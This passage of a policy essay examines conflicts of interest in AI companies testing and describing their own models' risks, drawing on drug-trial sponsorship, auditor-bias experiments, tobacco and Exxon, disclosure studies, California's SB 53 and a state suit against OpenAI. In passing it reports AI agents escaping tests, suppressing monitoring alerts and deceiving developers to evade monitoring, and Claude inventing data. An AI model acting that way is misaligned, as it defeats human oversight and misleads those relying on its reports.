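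Governments also promote AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government that is trying to attract AI investment. The AI Office in Brussels enforces the AI Act but also helps European AI companies find customers, so it combines regulation and promotion, which Japan separated for nuclear power in 2012. Since the most advanced models come mainly from the United States, this conflict might make the office too strict with OpenAI and too lenient with a European developer such as Mistral.

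These are good reasons to divide the state's roles, and the nuclear and oil cases show that governments can do so. They do less to justify leaving the decision with the companies, whose conflicts are at least as large. A regulator's decisions are also easier to challenge, because courts can review them and legislators can summon the officials responsible.

### Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

The United States has no regulator with power over AI releases, and Trump has resisted creating one. He argues that slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The argument about China has some merit, since an American rule would not bind a Chinese developer. But law enforcement mostly acts after the harm is done, and it is unclear whom it should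 prosecute when a model breaks out of a test by itself.

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon official and the head of the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry.

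According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. It also warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among its leaders, is building a system for companies to report breaches and other failures. He also negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, so Anthropic would be reporting its failures to an official who has bargained with it on behalf of a customer.

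A working reporting system would give the government the notice a regulator needs. The Force has none of the other powers in the table, except any that its members' own agencies already have. Clayton has said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

He also defended combining the government's roles. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he told CNBC, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared this with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors while helping companies raise money. The aviation example supports his case less than it seems to. The Federal Aviation Administration had both jobs for decades, but Congress removed its duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people and critics blamed lax oversight.

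The Justice Department has similarly mixed aims. In November it announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions involving AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The founding memorandum directs prosecutors to notify the task force, when asked, before seeking charges in AI cases. This could prevent conflicting investigations, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a case against a favoured company.

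Trump's ties to the industry make that worry more concrete. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, advises him on AI, as does Sacks, the former AI adviser who needed waivers for his investments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned from Nvidia in November during a security scandal, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors.

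Congress may take a different view. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require wider reporting of safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, a power the European Commission already has in part. A bill granting that power would probably need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

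## Does control of the tests and the message distort them?

Self-policing could work without a regulator if executives with a stake in a model still judged its dangers accurately and described them honestly. Researchers have measured how much similar conflicts of interest shift people's judgment in medicine and accounting. Lawsuits and journalists have exposed internal papers from tobacco and oil companies that show what their staff knew while the companies were reassuring the public. There is much less direct evidence about AI companies, and some critics think these companies overstate the risks.

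### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, much as AI developers run their own safety tests. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion in its favour.

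The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, the closest match to an AI safety test. The ratio for harms was 1.37, with a margin of error from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have made reassuring findings about side effects less common or much more common.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on keeping patients and doctors blind to the treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. A sponsor can bias a trial before it starts, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, and a reviewer who checks only the method would miss this. Similarly, an AI developer could choose a biological-weapons test that its model was likely to pass, then run it flawlessly.

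Companies drop weak drugs early, so the ones that reach a large trial may be more likely to work. That could be an innocent explanation for part of the 1.27, but it doesn't explain conclusions that go further than the results.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a newer study of 409 industry-sponsored trials, found a similar pattern. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The gap was smaller between trials where only company employees analysed the data and the rest (93% against 87%), and chance could explain it. Heavily cited trials are also unusual, because successes attract citations. In surgery, however, the evidence is mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies, of which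 five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

Erick Turner and colleagues showed in 2008 how much better a company can make its product look by choosing what to publish. The FDA's files listed 74 antidepressant trials. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that Turner's team thought made them look successful. A doctor who read only the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. Turner's team could work this out only because the FDA had a list of every trial, and the public has no such list of AI safety tests.

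### Bias without intent

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can set a client's interests aside when they try to. In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five difficult accounting cases. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had reasons to be strict, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a criminal conviction, and they had been told on the consent form that the study concerned independence and bias.

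In the second experiment, participants worked in groups of four, acting as the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value for the researchers. To encourage accuracy, the researchers paid agents an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Agents for the seller put the value at $17.6 million on average, and agents for the buyer at $9.8 million, although they had all read the same documents.

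The agents knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when their estimates were on average $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet they were within $1.5 million of the right answer, but only 25% were.

AI leaders may sincerely care about safety, as their defenders often say, and still misjudge it. The agents in these experiments were probably sincere too, since they were paid for accuracy in their private reports and had nothing to gain from lying. An honest executive whose company needs a launch could misread a borderline test in the same way without noticing. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called this process "moral seduction" because professionals are often unaware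 of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Asking executives whether money sways them therefore reveals little, even if they answer truthfully.

The experiments also cast doubt on whether paying safety testers in cash instead of shares would make them less biased. Agents on a flat fee were biased too, and the pay scheme made no clear difference to agents' private estimates. The bias seemed to come from working for one side. But only 56 agents took part, divided among three pay schemes, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The sums were also tiny compared with the value of an AI researcher's shares. Cash pay still seems worth having, though it may leave much of the bias in place.

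Unlike players in a laboratory game, real evaluators have professional reputations to protect and colleagues to argue with them, which may reduce the bias. But they also spend years with the same employer, whereas a game lasts about an hour, and this longer relationship may increase the bias.

### What the tobacco companies and Exxon knew

Litigation made public millions of pages of tobacco companies' internal documents, so historians can compare what the companies knew with what they said. In January 1954 the main American manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. A year earlier, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had surveyed the research for the company and found that the evidence tended to confirm the link. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that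 nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the chief executives of seven companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

The tobacco companies denied fraud and defended many of their statements as opinions in a scientific debate. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, rejected that defence and found that they had deceived the public for decades. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

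Outsiders can check Exxon's temperature projections against the warming that followed. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's staff. They found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. On average, these predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government models. Ten of the 16 were consistent with the warming that followed, or 12 after adjusting for how much greenhouse gas the forecasters had expected.

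In 2000 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although Exxon's own scientists had been making them for about 20 years. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Exxon denies that it hid what it knew and says its critics have reached the wrong conclusions. It can point to a 2019 ruling by a New York judge that the state had failed to prove the company misled investors about how it accounted for future climate costs, though that was a narrower question. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check how they selected documents, but it doesn't change what Raymond said or the temperature record.

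Exxon's scientists also published some of their projections in journals. Their research was good, but executives distorted it when they spoke to the public. An independent evaluator who checked Exxon's climate models would have approved them but not corrected what the executives said. Most proposals for outside audits of AI also concentrate on the tests, so an executive could still describe an accurate test misleadingly.

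These cases show that companies can misrepresent risks they know about, but not how often they do. The tobacco and Exxon cases are famous because the companies' public statements differed so much from what they knew privately. A company that described its risks accurately would not have attracted the same investigations.

### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

The simplest way to check developers' scores for bias would be to compare them with outsiders' scores for the same models on the same tests, but such pairs are rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

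A gap like that doesn't show which score was wrong, or that anyone cheated. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on 14 tests and compared the answers with official records. In one test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only blank answers, which had scored zero. The rerun produced real answers with low scores. This looks like a technical fault, and nobody stood to gain from it.

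Developers could help outsiders explain the gaps by publishing how they ran their tests, but they rarely do. For results that both a developer and an outsider had reported, Reuel and colleagues found that developers had supplied none of the settings needed to repeat the test. Outsiders had supplied only 16.6% of them.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) gives better evidence that reported scores lean in developers' favour. It tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can search it. The researchers ran each model with many plausible instructions and found that most developers had reported a score above the middle of the resulting range. They point out that this need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the score from whichever instruction worked best during development.

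The same freedom could lower scores in a safety test, where a developer gains by reporting the lowest one. The product team in the earlier example, which reran a biological test until the model scored below the threshold, might sincerely believe it had found the right instructions.

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a company choosing a flattering version of its model to test. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Meta disclosed in a note in the announcement that it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later came 32nd. Meta said it routinely experimented with different versions, and denied training its models on test questions. Shivalika Singh and colleagues then reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta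 had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the launch. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor, and LMArena disputed parts of their analysis.

The evidence above concerns how capable models are. No published study seems to have compared developers' and outsiders' results on dangerous abilities across many models. There is little data for such a study because few outsiders get to repeat the tests. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, included a third-party evaluation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise in its framework to have anyone replicate its tests unless the company's own advisory group asks for deeper testing.

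Thin reporting has causes other than commercial pressure. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scored developers' own reports for detail on seven topics, such as bias and environmental cost. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, averaged 0.5, and Ai2, a non-profit research institute, averaged barely more, at 0.6. Both scored zero for reporting on whether their models work less well for some groups of people than for others.

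Rushing a test can also distort it. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch that May. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the figure is right, staff had little time to find problems, but that doesn't show that the tests reached a wrong answer.

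### Disputed research at Google and OpenAI

Companies can also influence what the public learns about AI by deciding which papers their researchers can publish. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, helped write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the drawbacks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

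Neither side disputes that request, but they disagree about what followed. Gebru set out conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. He also said it had reached the company's reviewers a day before the deadline, when they needed two weeks. Colleagues replied that Google often let papers through at short notice. Reuters reported the same month that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper.

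The paper appeared in March 2021 anyway, so the public lost little of its content. The larger effect may have been on other Google researchers, who had seen what could happen to someone who refused to withdraw a paper. This is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers researchers chose not to write.

The evidence against OpenAI is weaker. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025 and has since joined METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The article also reports that some unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred to highlight benefits.

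OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. After Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI was not just a research institution, because it had put AI into the world and people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". He could have meant that OpenAI should solve problems as well as describe them, or that it should hold back a finding until it has a flattering answer. OpenAI's economists still work on jobs, and one of them spoke in April 2026 at an OpenAI event, *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI has not banned the subject, but it doesn't show that the company publishes unwelcome results. eWeek does not name a finished paper that OpenAI blocked. Such an example would make the case against the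 company much stronger.

When Miles Brundage, who later led the work on frontier AI auditing, left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the constraints on publishing had "become too much" for him. He also thought that some constraints were reasonable in industry, and had helped to write OpenAI's. He was sure that his own analysis had been somewhat biased, though he had tried to be impartial. His account is more useful than the anonymous ones because he signed it and included points in the company's favour.

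None of this is a documented case of an AI company hiding a known danger, as the tobacco companies did. Former OpenAI employees might have said more if their exit agreements had not once put their shares at risk for criticising the company. The best-documented interference with an AI company's message is still xAI's instruction, visible to users, that Grok ignore sources critical of Musk.

### The charge that companies exaggerate

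Other critics think that leading American companies talk up the danger of AI to protect their business. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. DeepSeek charged less than 4% of what OpenAI charged for generating text with o1, a model of similar ability. Competition like this gives companies with expensive models a lot to gain from rules that make cheap open models look reckless or illegal.

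David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted open models regulated out of existence were scaring the public with dubious studies. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

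The critics had interests of their own. Sacks held stakes in hundreds of technology companies, and Meta had built its AI strategy on open models. Anthropic's report also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, which counts against reading the report as an advertisement. On regulation, Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller developers from California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, though it is weaker evidence about its intentions toward large foreign rivals.

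OpenAI's conduct towards DeepSeek fits the charge better. In March 2025 it told the US government that DeepSeek was state-controlled, and recommended restrictions on Chinese models in allied countries. When reporters asked, it said it did not want to stop people from using DeepSeek and was concerned with the security of data centres. The warning may have been justified, but it was about a competitor. Five months later, OpenAI released open models of its own, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign against all open models.

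Altman also can't have invented his worry about AI to fend off DeepSeek, because he wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He could still have found the warning more convenient to repeat later.

One early warning looks exaggerated in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, but it was more excessive caution than deceit, since the company had described it as an experiment and admitted it was unsure of the danger.

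The best evidence in the companies' favor is that they have withheld products, since a company that only wanted attention could have issued a warning and sold the model anyway. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. ChatGPT came out that November and took most of the market. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 also cost them sales, though probably less than if either had paused alone.

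A warning is therefore more credible when the person giving it loses something by it. An executive loses nothing by giving speeches about a model that may exist in three years, or by warning about a rival's model. OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Cyber falls in between, because it came with limits on sales but also advertised the product.

But willingness to make sacrifices shows only that executives believe what they say. The experiments on auditors apply here too. Someone who founded a company to make dangerous AI safe, and hired people who share that fear, may sincerely overrate the danger. Brundage saw that this suspicion often leads people to dismiss urgent warnings from industry as hype, even if they are true.

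The charge of exaggeration is about as well supported as the charge of suppression. In both cases the motive is clear and a few episodes fit, but no internal document seems to show executives privately believing the opposite of what they say about catastrophic risk. Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's private messages public, so the lack of such a document is some evidence against both charges, though the case was more about money and control than safety tests.

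### Measuring the effect at AI companies

Researchers could measure bias in the tests by having a developer and an outsider each examine the same version of a model, with the same tools and number of attempts, and record their results before seeing each other's. If neither side were biased, the developer would report the lower danger in about half of the tests where their results differed. If they differed on 20 independent tests, the developer would report the lower danger in 15 or more only about 2% of the time by chance. The average gap between the scores would then show the size of the bias.

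The pairs should include models whose release was still undecided and models already on sale. If developers' danger scores were lower than outsiders' before a launch and matched them afterwards, commercial pressure would be a likely cause. It would be useful to look separately at products that customers buy for their hacking skill, because their developers have a reason to report high scores. If all the products were averaged together, the two opposite biases could cancel out and make developers look accurate.

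A register of tests would help show which results companies leave out. Developers would list each safety test before running it, as drug companies now do with most clinical trials, and outsiders could later count how many of those tests appeared in the system card. The European Commission can already demand documents from developers, so it could compile much of this record for past models without waiting for developers to volunteer it.

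To make public statements easier to check, a company could file its internal estimates of a model's risks with a regulator or auditor on the day its chief executive speaks about them, so that the two could be compared later. Executives could also attach dates and probabilities to their warnings. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, so by the middle of 2030 anyone will be able to check that claim against employment figures. Most warnings of catastrophe are too vague to check. A forecast of how many serious hacking incidents AI agents will cause next year would be easier to score, and several years of such forecasts would show whether an executive tends to overstate or understate the danger.

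## Do disclosure duties and bans on misleading statements protect the public?

Better records would let outsiders check what executives say about risk. If people could then allow for an executive's conflict of interest, there would be less reason to take decisions away from the executive. Lawmakers have often relied on this idea. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to deal with conflicts of interest includes disclosure, but their own experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice worse.

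### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people make better decisions when they know their adviser has a conflict of interest. Cain described the procedure in his dissertation of the same title. The researchers assigned 147 students to be either advisers or estimators. An adviser, who knew that a jar of coins held between $10 and $30, examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. The students did this for six jars.

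Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. One group of advisers was paid on the same terms. The other advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50. For some of these advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. All the advisers also gave the researchers a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

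| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

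Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about their conflict. Estimators trusted them less and discounted their advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4, so the larger discount did not make up for the increase. The average guess in the last column is almost perfect only because guesses that were far too high cancelled out guesses that were far too low.

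The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes made their estimates more accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when they could keep the conflict secret, and about $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand.

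Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations for why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. An adviser may exaggerate to make up for how much he expects the listener to discount his advice. He may also feel less obliged to hold back, because he has warned the listener and now thinks it is fair to exaggerate.

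An AI executive who mentions his shares at the start of an interview could react in the same way. His audience is also worse off than the estimators, who knew which way their adviser wanted to push them.

### When disclosure helps

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review other experiments in which disclosure did reduce bias, because listeners learned the true answer after each round or could punish an adviser for bad advice. They object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. The advisers knew the narrow range in which the answer lay, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. By contrast, a doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug usually has some honest reason to think it will work.

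Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but his objection applies well to AI. If a chief executive says a model is safe and an accident follows, outsiders will struggle to tell whether he lied, fooled himself or was unlucky. Forecasts with dates would help by giving the public some of the feedback that made disclosure work in the laboratory.

Disclosure also works better when the adviser can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help other people guess the number of filled dots in a grid. When every adviser had a conflict, disclosure backfired again, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. The researchers then let advisers choose between a payment for accuracy and a larger payment for a guess at least 100 dots too high. When the choice would stay secret, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when the other person would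 learn of it. Disclosure also raised the share of accurate guesses from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when it would stay secret and 16% when disclosure was compulsory.

By the same logic, a duty to publish executives' outside holdings could discourage them from buying into their company's suppliers. It would have much less effect on a founder's stake in the company itself, which he already owns and is already public knowledge.

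Evidence from medicine is mixed. After Massachusetts made drug companies disclose their payments to doctors, prescriptions for both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins fell. A federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

### California's ban on misleading statements

Under *California SB 53* (2025), *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

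The ban on misleading statements covers both understating and overstating a risk. An executive could break the law by saying on a podcast that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, when he has just read a test report showing that it can. He could also break it by telling investors that the model could design a pandemic virus, when his staff have found no sign of this.

SB 53 lets a company defend a statement by showing that it was made "in good faith" and was reasonable at the time, so sincerity alone is not enough. But the auditors in the experiments on unconscious bias gave sincere opinions about difficult cases, and many of those opinions would have looked reasonable. The law can therefore punish deception like the tobacco companies', but probably not an honest executive's habit of reading borderline results in his company's favour.

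Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety framework, has described the pressure behind that habit. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him as saying that the framework's rules put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to find that its models lacked the abilities that would trigger a slowdown. He added that he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. If he is right on both points, the exception would have covered those judgments.

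The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A fine that size would have little effect on Anthropic, but a court finding that it had misled people about a catastrophic risk would probably harm it much more.

SB 53 also creates records that investigators can compare with public statements. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the cuts where it safely can and keep the full version for five years. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

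Developers must also report certain incidents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and the developer was not testing for such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it is not obvious that OpenAI had to report it under either category.

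Another weakness of the law is that each company writes the framework it must follow. Gallagher points out that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. The company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. The California Legislature also dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030, according to its analysis of the bill.

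A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, worried that the law's ban would make companies say less about catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement a court might call misleading. The reports the law requires limit this problem, because a developer can't release a model without publishing something about its risks. But the worry seems justified for interviews and blog posts, where executives are often more candid than in official documents.

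From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents within 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

### The accusations against OpenAI

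The first prominent dispute about such a framework concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, argued that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

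If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their own frameworks. The introduction might also have misled people who did not read as far as page 29. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed the problem in the same document. No court or regulator seems to have decided the question, and Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model's release.

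California brought a much larger case on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had already escaped.

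The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state may have preferred these laws because they don't require it to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also offer stronger remedies than a $1 million fine. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, the attorney general, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

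OpenAI said the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. The court has not yet tested either side's account.

Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. The company told CBS News at the time that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that by November his office was saying OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. A court can enforce a subpoena, but not a request from a member of the public who doubts a system card.

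The case also shows why a company's lawyers might advise it to say less. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The state would have had less evidence against a developer that had never looked for the problem or had kept quiet about it. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to avoid finding or disclosing problems by making prompt, voluntary reports grounds for lower penalties.

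### What companies tell investors and customers

Securities law has stricter rules on misleading statements, but it protects investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 bars a company from misleading people about an important fact in connection with buying or selling its securities. The rule also covers private companies that sell shares, such as OpenAI. Now that Anthropic's shares are trading, almost anything Amodei says about a model could affect their price, and thousands of shareholders have reason to compare his words with what happens later.

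Shareholder suits under Rule 10b-5 are hard to win. Shareholders must show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not break the rule, though a half-truth can. If Anthropic said that it had tested a model for biological risk but left out that the model failed, investors could sue. If it said nothing about the test, they probably could not sue under this rule, even if the result was alarming.

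Companies also have some protection for forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings. That protection does not extend to an initial public offering, and investors don't have to prove that false statements in a prospectus were meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to describe its risks fully in October 2026. But a prospectus that lists everything from lawsuits to human extinction as a risk may protect the company without showing readers which danger its own staff worry about most.

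Shareholders who sue over a false statement must also show that it cost them money, not just that the company exposed other people to danger. If a misleading assurance keeps the share price high and the harm falls on other people, shareholders may have no loss to claim.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers and can act against deceptive business practices, including exaggeration, without proving intent. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC usually can't impose a fine for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order against repeating the claim and seek more than $50,000 for each later breach.

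Reuters reported on 30 September 2026, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that the FTC was investigating the AI industry, but the agency does not seem to have published any findings. The FTC is closer to the White House than a court or a state attorney general is, since its chairman helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

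### How far the state can make companies speak

The First Amendment limits what American lawmakers can force a company to say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Musk's social network challenged a California law that made large platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies state their opinions on contested political subjects. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

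Courts are more tolerant of rules that make a seller disclose plain facts about a product. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The appeals court made a similar distinction in November 2025, when it temporarily blocked a law requiring companies to report their financial risks from climate change but not a companion law requiring them to report their emissions.

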